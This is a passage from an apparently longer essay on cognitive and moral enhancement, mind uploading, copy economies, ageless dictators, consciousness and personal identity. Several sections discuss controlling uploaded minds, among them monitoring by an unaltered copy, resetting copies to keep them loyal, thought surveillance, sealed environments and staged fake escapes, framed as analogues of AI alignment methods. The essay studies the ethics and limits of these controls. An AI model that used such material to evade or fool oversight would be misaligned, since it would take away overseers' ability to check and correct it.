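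Hopes for oxytocin have faded somewhat. A famous 2005 experiment found that it made people more trusting with money, but a much larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect. *Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022), a review of twenty studies, reported a trend towards an association between hormones and moral judgement that depended heavily on the person and the situation.

The best evidence about actual conduct comes from people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In 2012 Paul Lichtenstein and his colleagues used Swedish records to follow more than 25,000 people with the diagnosis. Men's rate of criminal convictions was 32 per cent lower when they were on medication than when they were off it, and women's was 41 per cent lower. Doctors have also tried anticonvulsants on prisoners with aggressive outbursts, according to *Cultivating conscience*. These treatments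 help people who struggle to control their impulses, but a tyrant who has planned for decades does not have that problem.

Nobody has shown that a drug makes healthy people behave better for years, let alone healthy people with great power. Savulescu has since joined a team reviewing the ethical arguments about psychedelics as moral enhancers (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025, *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*). In *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, Kudlek (2022) found no consensus in the field on any relevant aspect of the subject. For a small team of enhanced researchers, choosing good people would matter far more than any medical treatment.

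### Do cleverer people cooperate more?

Harris thinks moral enhancement must largely consist of cognitive enhancement, because understanding the consequences of our actions helps us act well. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also doubt that the two can be separated. If they are right, cognitive enhancement might make people somewhat safer without a separate moral treatment.

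The most useful experiments are in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019). Students at the University of Warwick took a test of reasoning with patterns and other tests, then returned two days later to play games for money. In the main treatment, the researchers had sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them. Across all the treatments, including some that sorted students by personality, 792 students took part.

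In the main game, a prisoner's dilemma, two anonymous players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 48 points if they cooperate and 25 if they defect. If only one defects, she gets 50 and her partner gets 12. After each round there is a 75 per cent chance that the same pair will play again, so a match lasts four rounds on average.

Defecting on a cooperative partner gains 2 points immediately but loses points overall if the partner then defects from then on. The defector can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points, while two players who keep cooperating can expect 4 × 48 = 192 each.

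Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the higher-scoring groups reached 80 to 90 per cent cooperation, while the lower-scoring groups stayed at about 40 per cent. Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to small lapses. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 extra points but lost them many more later. In a different game, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups cooperated equally well.

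When the researchers mixed higher-scoring and lower-scoring students, cooperation rose over time and the lower scorers earned more than they did among themselves. This offers some hope that enhanced people would benefit others.

But the higher-scoring students were no kinder. They were as likely as the lower-scoring students to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, cooperating was less worthwhile and both groups mostly did little of it, though cooperation rose in one higher-scoring session. Intelligence seems to have helped people notice when cooperating was to their advantage.

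Cooperating does not always earn a player the most points. Suppose one player is so powerful that her partner cannot retaliate and has to keep cooperating. If she defected every time, she would score 4 × 50 = 200 points instead of 192, and her partner would score 48 instead of 192. A selfish player who understood the game perfectly would defect to gain the extra 8 points.

A later study by three of the same economists, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, is also less reassuring. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that cooperation fell when players learned each other's intelligence, because cleverer players put less trust in less able partners. In one version of a coordination game, the cleverer players tried to force the outcome they preferred. These findings are relevant to enhancement because enhanced people would usually know that they were enhanced.

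These players were all students within the ordinary human range of intelligence. They had equal power, and in the original study they earned about £20. The results are fair evidence that a somewhat cleverer population would keep its agreements better, but they cannot show how someone far beyond that range would treat people she no longer needed.

### A mind that edits itself

Yudkowsky has argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and, with his current values, would not want them. A kind upload should likewise try to protect its kindness. This is a good reason to expect an upload to refuse harmful changes whose effects are known in advance, but hardly anyone would know what an edit to a brain would do.

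Suppose an upload makes fifty edits to improve its memory and concentration, and each has a 98 per cent chance of leaving its concern for other people intact. The chance that this concern survives all fifty is about 36 per cent. The upload may not notice the loss, because after each edit it uses its altered mind to judge the next one. If an early edit makes it a little less patient with slow people, the next such change will seem less objectionable.

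Competition could make uploads take these risks even if they understood them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers an alteration that makes workers more productive but might change their values or drive them insane. Firms that refused it could lose their business to firms that accepted it. He thinks such competition could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and uploads would consider "utterly devoid of value".

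An employer could keep an upload's loyalties from drifting by running it for a short time, deleting it and starting again from the same file. But each restart would also erase everything the upload had learned, and any fault in the original's character would be permanent.

A project could instead let one copy of an uploaded person improve itself while an unaltered copy monitored it and had the power to stop it. This would work well while the two were close in ability. Once the improved copy was far ahead, the unaltered one would have to judge plans it couldn't understand, which is the same problem people expect to have with a superintelligence.

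Genetically enhanced people are much safer in this respect. They cannot rewrite their brains overnight, and parents can see how one generation turned out before choosing genes for the next.

### Wages and votes among copies

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is the most detailed attempt to work out what copying uploaded people would do to an economy. He expects employers to copy the most productive workers so many times that most uploads would descend from fewer than a thousand people. Wages would fall to roughly the cost of running a copy, too low for biological humans to live on. Humans who owned land or shares could become rich, because the economy might double every month or so, but anyone with only their labour to sell would depend on charity or the state.

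This would not happen immediately. The chips for one upload might cost $40,000 an hour today, and at that price few workers would be worth copying. If the cost halved every two years, it would fall to about $39 after twenty years, and copies could then undercut lawyers and programmers. Shulman describes the same process, in which people make more copies for as long as a copy earns more than its computer costs to rent.

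Copying would also disrupt elections, because existing democracies rely on nobody being able to create adult supporters quickly. In a town with 10,000 voters, an upload that could afford 10,001 copies on polling day could outvote everyone else. The town could refuse to let copies vote, but if they were people, it would be denying most of its population the vote. It could instead make all the copies share one vote, which seems reasonable at first but less so once they have lived separate lives for ten years.

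### Armies of the same person

Shulman is mainly concerned about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Most people would object to being deleted after an hour's work, but uploads who didn't would be much more profitable. Their employer could save them when they were rested and alert, use a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. The employer could also try a new training method on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Shulman expects such groups to outcompete everyone else in an unregulated market.

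Market selection undermines the main reason for trusting uploads. Even if the first uploads were typical, decent people, the market would favour those with a very unusual attitude to their own deaths, whether or not they were decent.

Military threats that now deter governments might not deter a superorganism. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That prospect would terrify ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletion and replace the dead once it had built new computers.

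A government could also fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person, and reset them regularly to an earlier state so that they stayed loyal. Shulman notes that it could assign a separate copy to watch each resident. He says such a force could defend a liberal constitution or maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

The same methods might help countries keep agreements, including an agreement not to build superintelligence. Two rivals could send joint inspection teams made up of copies that each side trusted. The countries would let the inspectors send out only short public messages and would afterwards restore them to an earlier state, so that nobody brought military secrets home. If this worked, it would solve one of the hardest problems with a long halt to AI development, but both countries would have to trust the computers that ran the inspectors.

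Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, which presents the paper as support for Yudkowsky's view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson instead expects many groups of copies that compete and trade. Competition might prevent a single tyranny, but it would also keep pressure on the groups to make risky edits. Avoiding both dangers would require laws that limit copying, and a country that adopted them could fall behind one that did not.

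### Rulers who do not age

In September 2025 a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin, 72, telling Xi Jinping, also 72, that people could become immortal by replacing their organs. Pattillo (2025) reports that scientists see major obstacles, including that nobody can transplant a brain, but To Vima describes research on ageing as a state priority in Russia. If anyone finds a treatment, dictators will be among the first to get it, which could prolong dictatorships that would otherwise end when the dictator dies.

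Most dictatorships survive the death of a dictator in office. In research for *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime remained in place throughout the following year in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit. Coups occurred in the year of the leader's death in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent after other exits, according to Good Authority. Even a dictatorship built around one man outlives him about 80 per cent of the time, according to Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

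These comparisons understate how much a dictator's death matters. A dictator who dies in office has usually kept his supporters' loyalty, so his regime was already secure. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in 2009 by comparing assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, often by luck. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after one survived.

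A regime can also survive its ruler and become much less cruel, as Stalin's did under Khrushchev. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves office, particularly if he had ruled for at least twenty years.

| Rulers in power for at least 20 years | Died in office | Democracy followed their exit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 24% |
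| Personalist | 40% | 20% |
| Personalist and aged 65 or over | 50% | 8% |

If ageing caused all the deaths in the last row, and nothing else changed, curing it would prevent half of such rulers' departures from office and roughly double their expected remaining time in power. That would be very bad for the people they rule, but it is far short of lock-in. Protests and civil wars would still remove some of them, and subordinates would have more reason to attempt a coup if they could no longer wait for the ruler to die.

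The risk that a succession will end a regime accumulates over time. If a regime had an 87 per cent chance of surviving each ruler's death, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving five, whereas a ruler who never aged would spare it those successions.

The greater danger is an ageless ruler with a police force that never disobeys. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that protests often succeed because soldiers or police refuse to protect the leader. A force of loyal copies or obedient AI would not refuse. A cure for ageing alone would make tyranny last longer, but such a force might make it permanent even if the ruler grew old, since he could choose an heir whom the police would also obey.

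### How the dangers compare with those of AI

A generation with 30 extra IQ points, spread across many families and countries, would be a much smaller threat than a superintelligence with unknown goals. The enhanced people would still need other people, and they would take decades to reach positions of power, so laws and institutions would have time to adapt. Some might build dangerous AI, but the danger would then come from the AI rather than from enhanced people holding power.

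Uploads that could copy and edit themselves would bring many of the same dangers as AI, though probably more slowly at first, because they would be expensive to run and brains would be hard to improve. The delay would help only if governments used it to control copying and risky edits.

Enhanced or uploaded people would bring some new dangers because they would have human motives. An indifferent superintelligence might kill people because they were in its way, but a human ruler may want revenge, worship or other people's pain. A permanent tyranny under such a ruler could be worse than extinction. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann proposed research into tests for malevolent traits that people could not cheat, partly to keep malevolent people away from powerful technology. Shulman suggests that developers could observe copies of an upload in staged situations before trusting it, which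 would test the upload more thoroughly than any politician is tested.

An upload might also be harder to shut down than an AI. A government that discovered a dangerous upload with a million copies could not safely assume that switching them off would kill no one, the way developers usually do when they switch off a misbehaving AI.

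## Whether an upload would be conscious, the same person, and safe from abuse

A company that offers digital immortality implies that the upload will be conscious, that it will be the same person as the customer, and that no one will abuse her while she is stored on someone else's computer. Some of these promises could be true while others are false. For example, the upload might be a conscious person who loves the customer's children, even though the customer died during the scan. Scientists could solve every technical problem in emulation and still not know which promises were true.

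### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is for anyone who tastes coffee or has a headache. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers leans towards functionalism. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

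Chalmers's main argument, from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), starts by assuming the view he rejects, that silicon cannot support consciousness. On that assumption, there could be a robot whose chips have the same connections as a man's neurons and respond to signals in the same way. The robot would behave exactly as the man does but feel nothing.

Suppose surgeons turn the man into the robot one neuron at a time. They replace the first neuron with a chip that gives the same output as the neuron would for every input. The neighbouring neurons carry on as before, because the signals reaching them have not changed. The surgeons continue until they have replaced every neuron. At every stage, the man says and does what he would have without the surgery.

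The patient whose neurons are replaced with chips was conscious at the start and, by assumption, is not at the end, so his experience must have disappeared somewhere in between. If it disappeared all at once, a single chip made the difference, and the surgeons could turn his experience on and off by swapping that chip with the neuron it replaced. Chalmers objects that, as far as anyone knows, the basic laws of nature contain no such sudden jumps.

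The other possibility is that the experience faded. Chalmers imagines someone halfway through the process at a basketball game, who talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache. But he actually experiences only a tepid pink, a distant rumble and the mildest twinge. He is awake and rational, yet he is wrong about everything he is feeling and has no way to find out. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because rational people who pay attention to their experiences can usually describe them fairly well. He concludes that the man's experience would probably persist, and that the robot would therefore be conscious too.

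In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) appeals to vagueness. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time goes bald without any single strand making the difference, and for a while there is no fact about whether he is bald. Mogensen suggests that an experience might be a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only something made largely of neurons counts as a brain. If so, halfway through the surgery there would be no fact about whether the patient was having his original, vivid experience or none. He would never have a faded experience, so he could not be mistaken about one.

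This reply requires accepting that there may be no fact about whether a man who says he is in agony feels anything. That is much harder to believe about pain than about baldness. But the philosopher Ned Block identified a weakness in Chalmers's argument too. The man at the basketball game seems to have something badly wrong with his ability to observe his own mind. Chalmers calls him healthy because he functions like a healthy person, which assumes that only functioning counts.

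The argument also applies only to perfect replacements, so it would not show that an upload was conscious if its makers had used machine learning to fill gaps in the scan.

### Simulated brains and simulated storms

The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program can never be enough to produce a mind. He imagined himself in a closed room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that would convince any Chinese speaker. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, although he has done everything a computer would do.

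The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Another reply, closer to uploading, is that a program might understand Chinese if it reproduced the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that such a program would leave out "what matters about the brain, namely its causal properties" (University of St Andrews, *Objections and Responses*). He believed that brains cause minds much as stomachs cause digestion, and a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything. He accepted that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he never worked out which powers those were.

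Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but he argues that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts work together. His replacement argument is meant to show that the same is true of consciousness. He answers the intuition that a computer or a set of water pipes couldn't be conscious by saying it seems equally strange that a hundred billion neurons can be.

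The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has a more precise reason to doubt simulated brains. His integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. This quantity, called Φ (phi), depends on the physical connections inside the system. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes Tononi and Christof Koch's example of two small networks that respond identically to every input. Signals in the first network loop back to earlier components, and it has some Φ. The second has more components, but its signals only travel forwards, so its Φ is zero.

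On this theory, a brain and a flawless digital simulation of it differ in the same way. *Consciousness* (2014) compares the simulation to a computer model of a giant star, which does not bend space around the machine running it. The computer itself is a real object, but each of its components exchanges signals with only a few others. Tononi and Koch suspect that it would therefore break down into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers asked the theory's supporters why an ordinary computer would not then be at least slightly conscious. Perhaps it would be, but many tiny, separate experiences would not give someone who uploaded their mind the continued life they had hoped for.

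According to *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), the theory allows for a conscious machine made of silicon parts that are physically connected like neurons. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons with such parts, she might therefore remain conscious. She might then lose consciousness if someone moved the same processing to an ordinary computer, even though she would keep talking in both cases.

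Many researchers reject integrated information theory, and in 2023 more than a hundred of them signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. The theory implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a person, even if the grid does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepts this implication, but most people would take it as a sign that the theory had gone wrong.

### Why asking the upload would not help

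Sandberg thinks philosophy alone will not settle whether software can suffer. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests that people may have to build a human emulation and ask whether it is conscious and in pain.

An accurate upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would reproduce the brain processes that make people say so. Chalmers, Searle and Tononi would all predict this answer, so it could not show which of them was right. Replacing some of a living patient's neurons with chips would not settle the question either. If she said after the surgery that half her vision had gone dark, the chips would evidently not be doing what the neurons had done. If she reported no change, that would not favor any of the theories, because they all predict that report from a patient with perfect chips.

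In 2019 Adrien Doerig and his colleagues used similar reasoning against integrated information theory. They argued that if two networks behave identically in every experiment, no experiment could show that only one of them is conscious. This argument raises serious doubts about whether science can test the theory, but the theory might still be true.

Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying about uploading once they have friends with partly artificial brains who seem normal. He is probably right about what people will believe, but if the belief were false, a whole society could upload itself without noticing that anything had gone wrong, because those who had already uploaded would still say it had gone well.

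### One woman and two copies

Suppose uploads are conscious. Maria is 70 and has a fatal illness. On Monday a hospital scans her brain without harming it, and on Tuesday two uploads wake in separate virtual houses while Maria is still in her hospital bed. All three remember Monday's breakfast, and each thinks she is Maria. The one in the hospital dies on Friday.

They cannot all be right in the ordinary sense. If both uploads were the same person as Maria, they would also be the same person as each other, yet by Wednesday one might be enjoying a novel while the other was crying.

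On the biological view, a person survives only as long as her living brain or body does. On this view, Maria was the woman in the bed, who died on Friday, and the uploads are new people with her memories. Chalmers illustrates the point with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, though the twin's survival might be some consolation.

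In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker distinguishes a particular individual, or token, from the type it belongs to. A fire can destroy one copy of a novel without destroying the novel. Walker thinks uploading would lose the token but save the type, and that someone could reasonably find this worthwhile.

On the psychological view, a person survives if her memories, beliefs and character continue in the right way. That seems to make both uploads and the woman in the bed Maria, which is impossible because three people cannot be one person. Supporters can avoid this by adding that Maria survives only as her closest continuer, the later person most closely related to her. While the woman in the bed is alive, she is presumably the closest continuer.

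The extra condition makes Maria's survival depend on whether anyone starts a second upload, which is hard to believe. Suppose the scan had killed her and the hospital had started a single upload, which would then have been her. If a technician in another building had started a second upload at the same moment, the two would have tied, and Maria would not have survived as either.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from such cases in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that people should care less about identity and more about whether someone in the future will be psychologically continuous with them. Maria has two such people. Strictly speaking, neither is Maria, but Parfit thought her position was about as good as ordinary survival. The uploads don't remember her last four days, so on this view her death on Friday is like a patient forgetting most of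 a week.

The American psychiatrist Michael Cerullo went further in a 2015 paper, arguing that identity itself can branch, so that Maria's consciousness continues in the woman in the bed and in both uploads. Each would be a continuation of Maria without being either of the others. This is simpler than the closest-continuer view, because Maria's survival does not depend on what happens in another building. But if one virtual house is red and the other is blue, it is unclear what she should expect on Monday night, since she cannot expect to wake up and see both colours at once.

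Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. Asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, 38 per cent thought the traveller would survive and 31 per cent thought she would die. The organisers asked about uploading in 2020, and about 54 per cent called it death and 27 per cent survival.

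### Scanning at once or replacing slowly

The scanning methods currently envisioned would destroy the brain. Chalmers would hesitate to undergo one, but he is fairly confident that he could survive if chips replaced his neurons one at a time.

He imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain every month for 100 months. It would be strange to say that the man died in any particular month. If each step leaves him the same person, he must still be the same person at the end. Anyone who thinks that one small step could kill him should also worry about the neurons that everybody loses in ordinary life.

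The surgeons could then work faster, over hours, minutes or seconds, and at the limit replace the whole brain at once. It is hard to see why the speed should matter, so the argument that gradual replacement is safe also makes destructive scanning look safer.

Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential. People usually accept that a ship remains the same ship if its planks are all replaced over many years, but that a replica built from scratch is a new one. But in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) reject the common view that gradual replacement preserves identity and scan-and-copy doesn't.

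An old variation on the ship story supports them. Suppose the surgeons kept every neuron they removed and later reassembled them. There would then be one woman with Maria's original brain and another with a brain of chips, and the first would have a strong claim to be Maria. The second woman's claim would then depend on whether the surgeons had thrown the old neurons away, which is odd.

### What a dying person should do

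The table assumes that the upload would be conscious and that its life would be worth living.

| View | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement | Advice to a dying person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Death | Death at some stage | Keep the living brain, and think of an upload as an heir |
| Psychological, with no branching | Survival if there is only one copy | Survival | Accept, but forbid a second copy |
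| Parfit's | About as good as survival | About as good as survival | Accept, however many copies there are |
| Cerullo's | Survival in every copy | Survival | Accept, and delay any harmless scan until near the end |

The last piece of advice follows from what happened to Maria. After the scan, her own branch continued for four more days, and nothing she felt or learned in that time reached the other branches.

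Someone who cannot decide between these views can still roughly calculate whether a destructive scan is worth the risk. Suppose a woman with six months to live thinks an upload has a 60 per cent chance of being conscious, and a conscious upload has a 50 per cent chance of being her. By her estimate, she has a 30 per cent chance of surviving the scan. If the upload would run for 50 years, she gives up half a year for an expected 15. A healthy 30-year-old with 50 years left would lose expected years by making the same choice, unless she expected her upload to last more than about 167 years. Sandberg compares a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

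People who arrange to have their bodies frozen already face a version of this decision. Future doctors might repair and revive a preserved brain, or they might slice and scan it. Someone who holds the biological view should leave written instructions to wait for repair.

The calculation also assumed that the upload would have a good life. A small chance of torture could outweigh all the extra years, so the dying woman needs to know who would control the computer.

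### A person in a file

An upload would consist of a program and a large file recording the state of every simulated neuron. Whoever controls the computer could copy the file, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes fast, exact copying as one of the most basic features of software. They could pause the upload by stopping the program, and it would notice only that the clock had jumped. They could speed it up by running more steps each second. At a thousand times human speed, an upload left alone for an eight-hour night would experience eleven months of solitary confinement.

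Cruelty would also be much easier to hide. Torturing a human can leave scars, other people may witness it, and the victim may later talk. Someone who tormented an upload could save a copy beforehand and restore it afterwards. The restored upload would remember none of the abuse and would truthfully tell an inspector that everyone had treated it well. Only a record of the computer's activity could reveal the crime, and an abuser who owned the computer might control that record.

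Deletion is harder to judge. In *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release about his work, Sandberg asks what happens if someone kills one version of an upload and leaves others running. He told Live Science that uploads could have "partial deaths", such as being restored from a backup and losing only the memories formed since. Losing an afternoon this way does an upload little harm, but if two copies have lived apart for ten years and made different friends, deleting one is very hard to distinguish from killing a person.

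### Test animals and damaged people

Scientists would practise on animals before they emulated people. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, this means assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, people should assume that pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is also cruel.

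Sandberg recommends giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. That would work for many experiments but not for tests of pain relief, and removing pain would also make an emulated mouse less accurate. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has observed that scientists will probably need to experiment on real animals to make the virtual ones accurate enough, though some people hope that virtual animals will eventually spare real ones.

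The rule needs a lower limit, since nobody worries about a simulation of three neurons. Sandberg began thinking about the subject when he switched off his computer and realised that he had deleted a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was crushing underfoot. It will be harder to decide whether deleting an emulated mouse matters.

The first human emulations could be much worse off than the mice. Sandberg warns that early scans might be faulty and produce people with brain damage, whom their makers would have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch them off, and he is unsure whether researchers could store them and try again with a better scan. Storage seems kinder than leaving someone to run in confusion, since a paused upload feels nothing. But a laboratory could also use storage to ignore its mistakes, because the paused uploads couldn't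 complain.

### Making an emulation safe

Scientists would cause most of this harm by accident. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that careful people could do worse things deliberately to make an emulation safe. They imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of anyone in particular. At first she is barely coherent. The company adjusts her by trial and error until she can think clearly, then makes sure she will never act against human interests.

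Its methods resemble those that AI developers use or propose for their own systems.

| What the company does to Emma | Why | The wrong it may commit |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her believe she has escaped | To see how she behaves when she feels free | Deception |
| Monitors her thoughts | To catch dangerous plans early | Surveillance |
| Erases beliefs and goals it dislikes | To keep her loyal | Brainwashing |
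| Links unwanted thoughts to fear and stress | To stop her having them | Causing suffering |
| Keeps her in a sealed virtual world | To protect everyone outside | Confinement |
| Limits her abilities | To keep her controllable | Stunting |
| Deletes versions that fail | To start again | Destruction |

Bradley and Saad add that the company may wrong Emma by creating her for its own purposes, making her work without fair pay and giving her no political rights. One stage of the testing takes the company just under two years, during which Emma and her copies go through about ten million years of experience. Simulating that much experience would require far more computing power than anyone has now, but most of the treatment would be wrong even if it lasted only a week.

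Bradley and Saad argue that the company could not make up for all this by also creating pleasure. A person who punches a colleague has wronged her even if he once got her a large pay rise, and making later copies happy does nothing for those already deleted. The company might also say that a rival would treat Emma worse, but if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they were using to justify their behavior.

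A third defence is that the company could design Emma to be happy with her situation. But she does not start out with values that would make her happy with it, so the company would have to instil them through the same training that needs justifying. She also could not give informed consent while the company was deceiving her about where she was and what was happening.

Uncertainty about whether an upload is conscious does not remove the risk of mistreating it. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. On current evidence, they think it would be unreasonable to put the probability that her interests matter as much as a person's below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, mistreating her for ten million years would be equivalent, in expectation, to mistreating a person for 100,000 years. They want to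 delay creating such a mind until somebody knows how to make it safe ethically, though they do not claim that doing so is impossible.

### Whether a volunteer could consent for her copies

Emma is an extreme case, because her makers have to build her character almost from nothing. Supporters of emulation as a route to safe AI would rather copy one admirable person accurately, without changing that person's values. That would avoid most of the brainwashing and much of the suffering, but the copy would still need testing, since nobody could be sure that it was accurate or that it would stay trustworthy as it gained power.

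Unlike Emma, a volunteer could also consent before the scan. Participants in psychology experiments sometimes agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them for a while. An alignment researcher could similarly agree that her upload would spend three months in a sealed environment where some of what it saw might be false.

It is unclear whether the researcher's agreement would bind her upload. On the biological view, the upload is a new person who never agreed to anything, and she had no more right to volunteer it than a mother has to volunteer her adult daughter. On Cerullo's view, she was volunteering herself. But people can withdraw from experiments even after they consent, so the upload should be able to stop participating whichever view is right.

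A dangerous upload would want to stop the tests too, and the project could not release it onto the internet just because it asked. The project could let it choose between a comfortable life in a restricted environment and a long pause. That would still be confinement, but much milder than Emma's. The project would also need outsiders to check the computer's records, because the upload might not remember how its makers had treated it.

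### If uploads feel nothing, and if they do

If uploads are not conscious, uploading does not save anyone from death. An unconscious upload could still look for flaws in a plan to control AI, because that depends only on what the program does. It would also be more convenient for safety research than a conscious upload, because researchers could copy, deceive and delete it without wronging it.

If uploads are conscious but are not the people whose brains they copy, uploading would not save anyone from death, but it would create new people who need protection. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on a being's moral status. On that view, running on a computer would not in itself justify treating uploads worse than anyone else.

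People will probably have to act without knowing whether an upload would be conscious or the same person as the original. It would be sensible to treat an upload as though it could suffer, but a healthy person would be reckless to rely on that assumption and let someone destroy her brain to upload it.

Protecting uploads would make them less useful. It might be acceptable for both countries to restore Shulman's treaty inspectors to an earlier state after each visit if the inspectors had agreed to it, since each would lose only the memory of a short trip. An employer who starts a thousand copies of a worker every morning and deletes them every evening is harder to excuse. On Parfit's view, each copy loses little more than a day's memories, provided the original goes on living, but on the biological view, if it extends to uploads at all, the employer may be killing a thousand people a day.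 A law that allowed the inspections and banned the deletions would have to set how long two copies must live apart before they count as two people, which none of these theories specifies.
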